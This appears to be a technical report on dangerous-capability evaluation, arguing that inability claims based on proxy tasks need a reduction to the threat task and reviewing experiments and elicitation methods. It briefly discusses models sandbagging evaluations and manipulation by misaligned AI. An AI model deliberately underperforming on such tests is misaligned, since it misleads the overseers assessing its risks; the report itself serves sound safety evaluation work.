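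Reingold and colleagues give an example from complexity theory in which turning a solver for one problem into a solver for a harder one requires the first solver's code. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The harder version is to decide whether some choice for one group of variables makes the formula true for every choice for another group. An efficient program for satisfiability would yield an efficient program for the harder version. The construction writes the satisfiability program into a new formula and then checks whether that formula is satisfiable. No efficient procedure can solve the harder version just by calling a satisfiability solver, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

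Some reductions need a little information about the solver but not its code. Baecher, Brzuska and Fischlin, in *Notions of Black-Box Reductions, Revisited*, call a reduction "parameter-aware" if it receives figures such as the solver's success rate. One well-known proof in cryptography uses the success rate to take a majority vote over the solver's answers. If R repeats its calls to M in this way, the evaluator has to state the assumed success rate, because M might do the threat task less often than that and still be dangerous.

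In the two-version example, an evaluator could easily write a procedure that is not a reduction. Suppose the evaluator asks the solver for a triggering input and an explanation of the faulty line, then checks which version contains that line. This works with a solver that reads code the way a security researcher does. It fails with a fuzzer, a program that tries many semi-random inputs until something crashes, because a fuzzer cannot explain the flaw. The fuzzer can do the threat task, but the procedure cannot do the proxy when the fuzzer is its solver. If M fails with this procedure, the evaluator learns only that M does not find flaws and explain them in the expected way. The original R avoids this problem because it uses only the input and what happens in the sandbox.

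Many safety arguments rest on the assumption that a model needs a particular skill to do a harmful task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* distinguishes direct inability arguments, which are based on measured success at the harmful task, from indirect ones, which are based on evidence that the model lacks such a skill. A direct argument might require 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each manipulation task. The indirect argument relies on deficits in situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think). The indirect approach is attractive partly because it avoids realistic tests of manipulation, which need human participants.

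Turning the indirect argument into a reduction would require a procedure that can use any successful manipulator to pass a theory-of-mind test. It is hard to see how to write one, because a model that manipulated people by reusing messages that had worked on thousands of others might not help pass the test. The indirect argument may still be reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that manipulation requires theory of mind, and better elicitation on the test would not remove that assumption.

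### Would a capable agent find the reduction itself?

One might object that this matters only for weak models, since an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools) could invent R during the test. This is quite plausible in the two-version example, because the procedure is short and a competent programmer with a sandbox might well think of attacking both versions.

AI systems have also found much harder reductions. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) settles an open question about a geometric problem that arises in measuring how sensitive certain neural networks are to small changes in their inputs. It proves that, under standard assumptions, the problem does not become tractable when the number of dimensions is small. An automated pipeline of AI agents had independently proved a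 central case by reducing a known hard problem to the geometric one. The paper describes its own reduction for that case as different, and it uses 2k dimensions where the pipeline's uses 2k + 1.

This is good evidence that current systems can construct reductions, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted in a standalone test. The open question was about hardness, and reductions are the standard way to prove hardness, so the form of the answer was clear from the start. A model that has to choose between two versions of a program does not get that hint.

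Pan and colleagues, who used models from early 2026, gave their agents detailed written checklists. They report, from engineering experience rather than measurement, that small, ordered steps prevent the omissions that occur when agents plan from scratch. They also relied on people to verify that each algorithm was correct.

The objection is strongest when the translation is simple or well known and the agent has the same tools as R, time for several attempts, and instructions to use any method. For example, a model that can recover RSA private keys has probably also seen the textbook method for turning a private key into the factors of N. The objection is much weaker when the test allows only a short answer without tools, when the evaluator invented the reduction and never published it, or when the threat skill appears only under an unusual prompt. It also fails if the model is sandbagging,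 which general capability does not prevent.

The elicitation premise is still needed even if the objection is put in its strongest form. "An agent this capable would find R and use it" is one way of arguing for the premise, with the agent's own tools and planning as the elicitation procedure. The proof that R works can't establish this claim, because the proof would be equally valid for a model that never thinks of R. The claim is a prediction about how a particular model behaves under particular test conditions, so only experiments can support it.

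Relying on the agent to find R also gives up much of the proxy's safety advantage. If the agent solves the proxy this way, it produces working attack inputs during the test, so the evaluator needs the same precautions as for running R[M].

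## What experiments show about skills that do not carry over

Researchers can test a model on a pair of harmless tasks to see whether skill at one carries over to the other. In several experiments, models did well on one task and badly on a second task that a few lines of code could convert into the first. These results show that the elicitation premise can fail, but most come from older models, released between 2023 and 2025, so they do not show how often it fails for current systems.

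### Colouring a network and its complement

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) introduced a set of test problems called Everyday Hard Optimization Problems (EHOP). One of them is graph colouring, in which the solver receives a network of nodes, some of them linked, and must colour every node so that no two linked nodes share a colour, using as few colours as possible. The inverted version changes one word of the rule, so that no two *unlinked* nodes may share a colour. Nodes of the same colour must therefore all be linked to one another.

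Inverted colouring reduces to ordinary colouring. The complement of a network has the same nodes, but with links exactly where the original has none. A colouring that obeys the ordinary rule on the complement obeys the inverted rule on the original, so the reduction only has to list the missing links and call a solver for ordinary colouring:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def colour_inverted(nodes, links):
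    missing = [pair for pair in combinations(nodes, 2) if pair not in links]
    return colour(nodes, missing)
```

Suppose a network has five nodes and the links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Its complement links the other five of the ten possible pairs: 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 and 3–5. Two colours are enough for the complement, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 red and nodes 4 and 5 blue, because all five of its links run between those two groups. The same colouring solves the inverted problem, because in the original network nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and so are 4 and 5.

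A solver that overlooked the change of rule would colour the original network in the ordinary way. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 would then need three different colours, and one of the best possible answers would be red, blue, green, red, blue for nodes 1 to 5. That answer is wrong under the inverted rule because nodes 1 and 4 are both red but have no link.

In this report's terms, ordinary colouring can serve as the threat task and inverted colouring as the proxy, since the function for inverted colouring calls the solver for ordinary colouring. The reduction makes one call and does no colouring itself. The composite succeeds at inverted colouring with the same probability as the solver succeeds at ordinary colouring.

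### How the models scored

Duchnowski and colleagues generated 150 random networks, 25 of each size from four to nine nodes, and found the best colouring of each with an exact solver. They also collected 100 hard networks, on which a simple rule of thumb fails to find the best colouring. They made each inverted question by taking the complement of an ordinary one, so both versions have the same correct answers and are equally difficult.

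The table gives the percentage of networks that each of two models coloured optimally. GPT-4o, a standard language model from OpenAI, was told to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. In the last four rows, an exact solver coloured the network. The model wrote a program that stated the problem for the solver, and then translated the solver's output into an answer.

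| Model and method | Networks | Ordinary colouring | Inverted colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | Random | 60.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Hard | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | Random | 100.0 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | Hard | 98.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o, program for a solver | Random | 56.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o, program for a solver | Hard | 60.0 | 6.0 |
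| DeepSeek-R1, program for a solver | Random | 91.3 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, program for a solver | Hard | 94.0 | 38.0 |

An evaluator who knew only that R1 scored 38 per cent on inverted colouring might use the reduction to conclude that R1 could do ordinary colouring at most 38 per cent of the time. The reduction is valid, but R1 scored 100 per cent on ordinary colouring.

If the evaluator had run the composite instead, the code would have taken the complement of each inverted network, which would have restored the original. R1 would then have received the instances that it solved 100 per cent of the time (98 per cent for the hard ones), so the composite should score about the same. This is an inference from how Duchnowski and colleagues built the questions, since they did not report such a run.

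Without the procedure, R1 usually noticed that the skill was relevant but then failed to find the translation or carry it out. Duchnowski and colleagues searched its reasoning for the name of the textbook problem or a closely related term, and found one in every inverted colouring case. A mention does not prove that R1 saw how to use the connection, because its reasoning often included the thought that this was *not* the textbook problem.

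The program-writing results also suggest that translation is a source of failure. The exact solver does the difficult computation, so the model only has to state the problem correctly, yet R1 still lost 40 points on random networks and 56 on hard ones. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failures with this method, across all the EHOP problems. In 20 of these, R1 had miscopied the problem, often by omitting or inventing links in a network. But in 41 others, R1 broke the required format by writing more after its answer, and another 32 were errors in the Python code.

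### Other explanations for the drop

A model with a token limit (tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes) may run out before it answers. Duchnowski and colleagues also read 100 direct-answer failures by R1 and found that 93 had reached the token limit without settling on a solution. That figure covers all the EHOP problems, and the results for inverted colouring differ. On random networks, R1 gave a colouring that broke the rule 49.3 per cent of the time and an answer that the scoring program could not read only 12.7 per cent of the time. Even if every unreadable answer had been correct, R1 would have scored 50.7 per cent. On hard networks the same calculation gives 31 per cent. The token limit therefore explains only a small part of R1's drop.

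Running out of tokens may explain all of the drop for another model, Qwen3-32B. In its reasoning mode, with a smaller token budget than R1 had, Qwen fell from 77.3 per cent on ordinary colouring to 34.7 per cent on inverted colouring of random networks. The other 65.3 per cent of its answers were unreadable, and none was a wrong colouring, as one would expect if it had run out of tokens. When Qwen wrote programs for the solver, it scored 76.0 per cent on ordinary colouring and 75.3 per cent on inverted colouring. An evaluator who saw only the direct scores, 34.7 per cent for Qwen and 38 per cent for R1, would think the two models had the same weakness.

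Another possible explanation is that the models misread the question and solved the textbook problem. When GPT-4o worked step by step on inverted colouring problems, 40.7 per cent of its wrong colourings would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. But across the three EHOP problems, the average was only 10 per cent when the prompt included a worked example, and 16 per cent with the program-writing method. Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that misreading a word does not fully explain the difficulty. They did not publish the same breakdown for R1.

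Some of GPT-4o's prompts also began with a hint that the problem seemed to resemble graph colouring, or whichever textbook problem applied. On inverted colouring, adding the hint lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.7 per cent to zero when the prompt included a worked example, and from 14.7 to 2.7 per cent with the program-writing method. Hints helped in a handful of conditions, but in most of them the gap between the textbook problem and its variants remained. This is not very surprising, because the hint identifies a relevant skill but doesn't mention that the solver should take the complement. It may even have made GPT-4o more likely to apply the ordinary rule.

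Changing the story made a much larger difference. EHOP also presents each problem in three everyday versions. In one inverted version, a teacher wants to divide students into as few groups as possible so that everyone in a group is friends with everyone else. The networks and the rule are the same as in the inverted textbook version. R1 solved 77 to 87 per cent of the random instances in these everyday versions, compared with 38 per cent in the textbook wording. On hard instances it solved 80 to 94 per cent, compared with 23 per cent. GPT-4o scored 46, 15 and 4 per cent on the three stories, and 1.3 per cent in the textbook wording.

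So R1 could solve most inverted problems by itself, but the textbook wording hid this. The wording may have led it towards familiar methods for the ordinary problem, though the experiment cannot confirm that. An evaluator who had tried all four wordings and kept the best result would have recorded 86.7 per cent on the random instances without the reduction. But nothing about the textbook wording would have given an evaluator a reason to try the others, because it looks like the most precise way to ask the question.

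### Skills that did carry over

The other two EHOP problems also have inverted versions that reduce to the originals, but models' performance dropped much less on them. In the knapsack problem, the solver chooses items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the inverted version, it chooses items with the *least* total value that weigh at least a given amount. The best items to pack in one version are the ones to leave behind in the other.

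One example in EHOP has four items that weigh 1, 1, 3 and 3 kilograms and are worth 2, 2, 3 and 4 euros. With a limit of 1 kilogram, the best choice is the first item, worth 2 euros. The inverted version requires at least 7 kilograms, which is the total weight of 8 kilograms minus the 1-kilogram limit. The best choice is the other three items, which weigh 7 kilograms and are worth 9 euros.

R1 solved 62.7 per cent of the random knapsack problems in the ordinary version and 67.3 per cent in the inverted one. On the hard problems, its score rose from 48.7 to 62.7 per cent. GPT-4o also did no worse on the inverted version when it worked step by step, scoring 50.7 per cent compared with 48.0 per cent on the ordinary one.

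The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and its inverted version asks for the longest. To invert a problem, Duchnowski and colleagues subtract every distance from the same fixed number. Every round trip through the same cities has the same number of legs, so the shortest trip becomes the longest. When GPT-4o worked step by step, its accuracy fell from 31.3 per cent on the standard version to 17.3 per cent on the inverted one. R1's accuracy fell only from 34.7 to 28.0 per cent. All of R1's other answers in both versions were unreadable rather than wrong, so the token limit probably affected it most on this problem.

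The existence of a short reduction did not predict whether R1's skill would carry over. All three reductions are valid and about equally short, yet R1 lost 62 points on one, 7 on another and none on the third. Duchnowski and colleagues list several possible reasons why knapsack behaves differently, including how often the training data discusses it and how the inversion changes it, but could not single one out. It may matter that a solver can do inverted knapsack directly, by adding up weights and values much as in the ordinary version, whereas inverted colouring requires it to keep track of which links are missing.

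### Harder and easier versions of the same question

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that solves a hard problem also solves an easier one contained in it. Its benchmark, ConsisEval, consists of pairs of questions, one easy and one hard. The easy questions came from existing test sets: 298 school mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 270 instructions with a single constraint, such as a maximum number of words. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each question, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected it where necessary.

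The annotators required each hard question to need all the steps or knowledge that its easy version needed, plus something more. For example, one easy question says that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and asks how many bedrooms he has. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

Yang and colleagues measured consistency as the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. If P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard questions of pair i in one attempt, the consistency score is the sum of P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) over all pairs, divided by the sum of P(bᵢ).

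Suppose there are only two pairs. In the first, the model solves the hard question 80 per cent of the time and the easy question 90 per cent of the time. In the second, it solves the hard question 20 per cent of the time and the easy question 50 per cent of the time. The consistency score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.2), or 82 per cent, while the plain accuracy on the easy questions is 70 per cent. The two differ because the score gives more weight to pairs whose hard question the model usually solves.

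GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models tested, at 92.2 per cent. It scored 88.1 per cent on code, meaning that after it had solved a harder programming problem, its attempts at the easier version still failed about 12 per cent of the time. Its overall success rate on the easy programming problems was 85.5 per cent, so knowing that it had solved the hard version raised the expected success rate on the easy one by only 2.6 points.

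Solving the hard question raised the chance of solving the easy one far more for weaker models than for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B solved 34.5 per cent of the easy programming problems overall, but 74.7 per cent of those whose hard version it could solve. The contrast suggests that many of GPT-4 Turbo's remaining errors had little to do with difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was sometimes inconsistent because redundant information distracted it or because it misinterpreted the question.

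The consistency score does not distinguish random slips from lasting failures. A model that solves every easy question nine times out of ten would score 90 per cent, and an evaluator who gave it several attempts at each question would probably see it solve all of them. If a model always fails a particular easy question, more attempts with the same prompt do not help. Anyone making an inability argument would need to establish which kind of failure is occurring, because repeated sampling is an easy form of elicitation that fixes only random slips.

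The questions in each ConsisEval pair share steps, but this does not guarantee a black-box reduction between them. In the house example, dividing a solver's answer for the number of windows by two gives the number of bedrooms. But the annotators did not require such a procedure to exist, and a solver that had memorised the answer to the hard question might never take the shared steps. ConsisEval is therefore evidence about skills that people would expect to go together. EHOP tests reductions better, because taking the complement works with any colouring solver.

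### Putting the procedure in the prompt

If a model does not find the translation itself, an obvious response is to describe the procedure in the prompt. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested whether a written procedure helps with puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

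Reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues then included the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow its steps. Performance did not improve and still collapsed at about the same size. They found the same in Checker Jumping, a puzzle where two sets of checkers must swap places.

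In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object to experiments of this kind because, when a solution grows exponentially with the size of the problem, it is hard to tell reasoning failures from those caused by token limits and truncated output. They add that puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi follow a fixed pattern and so test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

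The objection is clearly right for large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. If each move takes ten tokens, the 8,191-move solution for 13 disks would not fit. But models began to fail at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models mostly stayed well below their limits and wrote less reasoning as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on a version with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger examples of that puzzle are rare on the web.

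Errors also accumulate in long answers, so a model can fail well before it reaches any limit. If it makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, it completes 255 moves without an error only about 8 per cent of the time, so it could fail even if it understood the algorithm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models cannot understand a procedure, but reasonable evidence that a procedure described in the prompt is not equivalent to one that code carries out. When an evaluator runs a composite, ordinary code does the bookkeeping, which a later section discusses as a remedy.

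This comparison is limited because the Tower of Hanoi prompt required models to carry out hundreds of steps, whereas taking the complement of a nine-node network means checking 36 pairs. A short description of a short reduction might help a great deal. Duchnowski and colleagues did not test this, since they named the textbook problem in their hints but did not explain the transformation.

### Measurements from 2026

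*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song and Han, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios. It is less clear whether skills carry over better in newer models than in GPT-4o and R1.

*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to EHOP. It starts with exam questions that have four options, exactly one of them correct. A program then turns the options into statements I to IV and generates a new question about which of several compound claims are true, such as "only II is true", "I or II is true" or "III is false". The right answer to the original question determines whether each claim is true. If the correct option is II, for example, all three of those claims are true.

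The compound question therefore reduces to the original. A program can call a solver on the original question and list the compound claims that follow from its answer. As with graph colouring, the program makes one call, and the program and solver together succeed as often as the solver does alone.

Models did much worse on the compound questions than on the originals. GPT-5.4 scored 57 per cent on difficult original questions and 32 per cent on compound ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57 and 27 per cent. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions in both formats, scoring 84 per cent on the originals and 79.5 per cent on the compound versions.

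Liu and colleagues tested two successive versions of three model families, which gives a rough idea of the trend:

| Family | Earlier version: original, compound | Drop in points | Later version: original, compound | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 72.7, 16.7 | 56 | V4-Pro: 61.8, 30.0 | 32 |
| GLM | 4.7: 74.2, 30.0 | 44 | 5: 69.7, 38.3 | 31 |
| Qwen | 3.5-Plus: 65.4, 18.3 | 47 | 3.6-Plus: 51.7, 5.0 | 47 |

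The gap narrowed in DeepSeek and GLM and stayed the same in Qwen. Part of the narrowing came from lower scores on the original questions, but scores on the compound questions also rose, by 13 points for DeepSeek and 8 for GLM.

These figures are much weaker evidence than the EHOP results. The models did not answer original and compound versions of the same questions. An adaptive procedure chose questions to suit each model, with at most 60 in each set. For GPT-5.4, sampling error alone gives the 26-point drop a standard error of about nine points or more. The scoring may also be too strict. Liu and colleagues describe one failure in which a model selected an option that was "technically true in isolation", but it is not obvious why that is an error on a question that asks for all true claims.

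They classified 408 failures and found that 367 involved a problem with combining judgements into a complete answer, while only 86 involved a misunderstanding of the logic (some involved both). In 58.3 per cent of responses to compound questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had recognised others as valid in its reasoning. The models had often done the difficult part, judging the options, but failed to turn those judgements into the required answer.

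Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a similar gap when they tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on writing and checking short proofs in formal logic. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they correctly rejected when shown that step alone. They call this epistemic instability, and find high levels of it even in top models that do well on a task in isolation. The problems and solutions are only a few pages long, so output limits are an unlikely cause. They also report rapid progress, with the best models now strong on several of the basic tasks.

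Code could use this skill at checking by showing the same model each step of a proof separately and asking for a new proof whenever the model rejects a step. Whether this would produce many more correct proofs depends on how often the model also rejects valid steps. Judging a single step is easier than writing a whole proof, so we should expect the model to be better at judging.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) warns against blanket statements about why models fail. It uses small, mostly older models to re-examine GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of altered school mathematics problems. One model's errors came mainly from arithmetic with larger numbers, while Llama-3-8B gave many empty answers. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse on the altered problems only with the benchmark's original prompt, and the paper finds no explanation for this other than patterns learned in training.

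None of these 2026 measurements repeats the colouring experiment on newer models, so they don't show whether current systems would still fail it. A model released in 2026 might solve inverted colouring of nine nodes easily, especially if it can write and run its own code, but that result would apply only to this pair of tasks.

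## How to supply the missing steps

DeepSeek-R1 would probably have solved the inverted colouring problems if a few lines of code had first taken the complement of each network. Running the reduction as code is one of several ways to supply the steps a model leaves out. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how much of the reduction R they supply to the model M. The last two train M on the proxy P instead of giving it R.

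| Method | What it supplies | What M still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe R in the prompt | The idea of using the threat skill, and the translation between the tasks | Carry out every step |
| Give worked examples | The same, in the form of solved cases | Work out the general procedure and carry it out |
| Give tools and a larger budget | A way to check results, and room for several attempts | Think of the procedure and carry it out |
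| Run R as a scaffold | Everything except the threat task | The threat task |
| Fine-tune M on P | Practice with correct answers or demonstrations | Connect its threat skill to P, or learn P some other way |
| Use reinforcement learning on P | A reward for each correct answer | Find a method that works by trial and error |

An evaluator can reasonably start with the methods that take the least effort. If M passes with any of them, the evaluator can no longer use this proxy to argue that M is incapable, and can stop there. If M fails with all of them, a more demanding method might still work.

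### Prompts and worked examples

The easiest method is to write the steps of R into the prompt. M then no longer has to infer that its threat skill is relevant or how to use it. This takes a few sentences and some time to try different wordings.

M still has to carry out the procedure, and the Tower of Hanoi experiment suggests that a written algorithm may not help when there are many steps. The description can also lead M to refuse. In the test with two versions of a program, M can answer the plain question by comparing them, but following the description means writing attack inputs, which M may decline to do. Evaluators can avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions even when they are harmful. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that such a model may still have some aversion to dangerous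 tasks.

Worked examples show M the procedure instead of describing it, and also show the answer format. Someone has to prepare them, and a complete example for the two-version test contains a working attack input. Examples that give only the answer, "A" or "B", are safer but don't show the method.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with giving examples in the prompt, using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Models performed similarly after fine-tuning but varied in how well they learned from examples in the prompt. For most models, fine-tuning worked better than prompting when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. With either method, what models learned carried over well only to the most similar language. A model's failure after a few worked examples is therefore weak evidence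 that it can't do the task, especially if the examples all involve one kind of flaw and the test involves others.

### Tools and a larger budget

Tools let M check its results, for example by running an input in a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) suggests giving the model a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. It also suggests generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

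Extra attempts help most when successes can be verified. Suppose each of M's attempts independently has a 20 per cent chance of triggering the flaw. With ten attempts per program and a sandbox to test each input, M succeeds on about 89 per cent of programs. If M instead guesses "A" or "B" ten times and gives its most common answer, it still scores 50 per cent. Real attempts on the same program tend to fail together, so the gain from the sandbox would be smaller in practice.

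METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published example guidelines for elicitation. Under these guidelines, evaluators should at least let the model reason step by step and give it a command line and some way of handling tasks that are too long for its context. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use the one that performs best.

These additions take engineering time and computing power, and a model with a command line needs closer containment. They also don't include an instruction for M to attack both versions. METR's examples of common failures include agents that submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left, and agents that work through logic themselves when they could write code.

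### Which failures to repair

However an evaluator elicits the model, they need to decide how much help to give before accepting a failure. METR distinguishes failures by how easy they are to fix:

- "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works for almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
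- "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one task that could cause problems on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Evaluators work on a development set of tasks before running a separate test set. They correct for spurious failures even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They try to remove real failures during development, but any that remain in the final test count against the model. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

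A failure to think of R is hard to classify. METR counts a failure as spurious if adding one piece of text to every prompt would fix it, and as real if each task needs its own hint. In a varied test, advice about comparing two versions of a program would apply to very few tasks, so the failure would be real and the evaluator would not need to correct it. But if the test consists only of the proxy, a description of R applies to every question, so the same failure is spurious. METR wrote its guidelines for general autonomous abilities, for which nobody has a reduction. An evaluator who bases an inability argument on R should always supply R, however METR's rule would classify the failure.

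METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and has not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. It asks evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works.

For misuse risks, Redwood Research suggests comparing the people doing the elicitation with the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors can probably supply more labour and skill than the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, but they cannot match the whole open-source community.

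### Running the reduction as code

If a scaffold runs R, M only has to do the threat task. Writing the code takes time, and M must do the threat task at least once for every question. Researchers have built such systems in cryptography and for very long puzzles, and in both cases the system did something the model could not do alone.

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacks encryption based on a problem called Learning With Errors. The attacker has to find a secret list of zeros and ones, given many lists of random whole numbers, each with a result b. To calculate b, the system adds up the numbers in the positions where the secret has a one, adds a small random error, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number q.

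Wenger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict b from the list of numbers for one particular secret. Ordinary code, not the transformer, then recovers the secret by changing one position of a list at a time and checking whether the prediction changes.

For example, let q be 11 and the secret be (0, 1, 0, 1), and ignore the error. The list (3, 5, 2, 4) gives 5 + 4 = 9. Adding 6 to the first number doesn't change the result, because the secret has a zero there. Adding 6 to the second number gives 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. The result has changed, so the secret has a one there.

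This works even if the transformer is not very accurate. A prediction counts as correct if it is within a tenth of q of b, so random guessing is correct about 20 per cent of the time. Wenger and colleagues start using the method once accuracy passes 30 per cent. The code averages over up to 50 lists for each position, which makes even a slight advantage over guessing detectable. Wenger and colleagues also use a simpler method. The code gives the transformer a list with one large number and zeros everywhere else, and a large prediction suggests a one in that number's position.

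Finally, the code tests each candidate secret against the original data. With q = 251, the differences between the true and calculated results have a standard deviation of about 3 if the candidate is right and about 72.5 if it is wrong. This test removes wrong guesses, as the sandbox does in the two-version example.

SALSA recovered secrets of length 128 with three ones, after 46 hours and about five million training examples. It often succeeded when the transformer had only begun to learn. Here prediction takes the place of the threat task, and recovering the secret that of the proxy. In a standalone test, asking the transformer for the secret would have produced nothing useful. Unlike a general-purpose model, each transformer learns from scratch to make predictions for a single secret. Wenger and colleagues did not claim they could break encryption in real use.

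In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model in their system, MAKER, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested began to fail at around eight disks.

MAKER calls GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, separately for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The code collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other, then puts the winning position into the next prompt. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning is more likely to have gone wrong in those cases.

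Suppose the model is right with probability p on each vote, its errors are independent, and there is only one wrong answer that it ever gives. The right answer then wins by k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If the model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring a three-vote lead before choosing a move reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of solving the whole puzzle to about 99.9 per cent.

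The errors were not completely independent. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding suspicious answers reduced these repeated errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses MAKER to illustrate the general principle that dividing up a long task and cross-checking each part can keep the overall error rate close to zero. But it notes that MAKER relies on random repetition rather than exact checks. In the two-version example, the sandbox provides an exact check.

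Meyerson and colleagues gave the model its strategy, so they tested whether it could follow a plan, not whether it could invent one. This is the right test for an evaluator with a written reduction, who already has the plan. The researchers also point out that some important problems may not divide suitably into small steps.

### Eliciting the threat skill inside the scaffold

Running R does not remove the need for elicitation, because M may do the threat task badly with the prompts and tools that R provides. Suppose M triggers the flaw in 60 per cent of programs when it has a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs) and in 20 per cent without one. The composite R[M] then scores 80 per cent with the debugger and 60 per cent without it. An evaluator who left out the debugger would seriously underestimate M, even though the code for R was correct.

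A prompt that works well for comparing programs may work poorly for attacking them. The evaluator should therefore try different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts on development instances of the threat task, as for the proxy, and fix these choices before the test.

In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that a custom harness, or scaffold, for each task and system would be the ideal way to get the best performance, but is currently impractical. A standard harness makes comparisons between systems fairer but can understate what a system can do. A reduction makes a custom harness more practical because it specifies most of the design in advance. Evaluators still have to choose the prompts and tools for the threat task, and general guidance may not help much. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers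 to other publications, including a protocol by METR, for scaffold and sandbox design.

### Training the model on the proxy

The evaluator can fine-tune M on questions paired with correct answers, or on human demonstrations of the proxy. This can remove refusals and formatting errors, and it may teach M to use its threat skill whenever it sees a comparison question. Fine-tuning requires enough examples and access to the model's weights or a training service. The evaluator can easily produce answers for the two-version test, since they know which version has the patch, but expert demonstrations are expensive.

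Redwood Research describes several reasons why this training might fail even if the model doesn't resist it. There may be too few demonstrations. Imitating people may work less well than the model's own approach. In one set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the humans might have lowered their scores. Some future models may have skills, such as learning on the job over a month, that training cannot easily reproduce.

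Fine-tuning can also miss a capability if the model has to answer immediately. If M finds flaws by writing an input, running it and trying again, it can't do this when it is trained to output just "A" or "B". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) acknowledges that fine-tuning does not help estimate how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold. A failure after fine-tuning is therefore no substitute for running R, unless the model has similar tools in both tests.

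Reinforcement learning rewards M for correct answers. It needs no demonstrations, so M can use strategies that people would not think of. It suits proxies that are easy to mark. However, it usually takes much more computing power than the other methods, and it can only reinforce strategies that M tries. If M never attacks the two versions, it never learns that doing so earns a higher reward. On a question with two options, guessing earns the reward half the time, so the signal is noisy.

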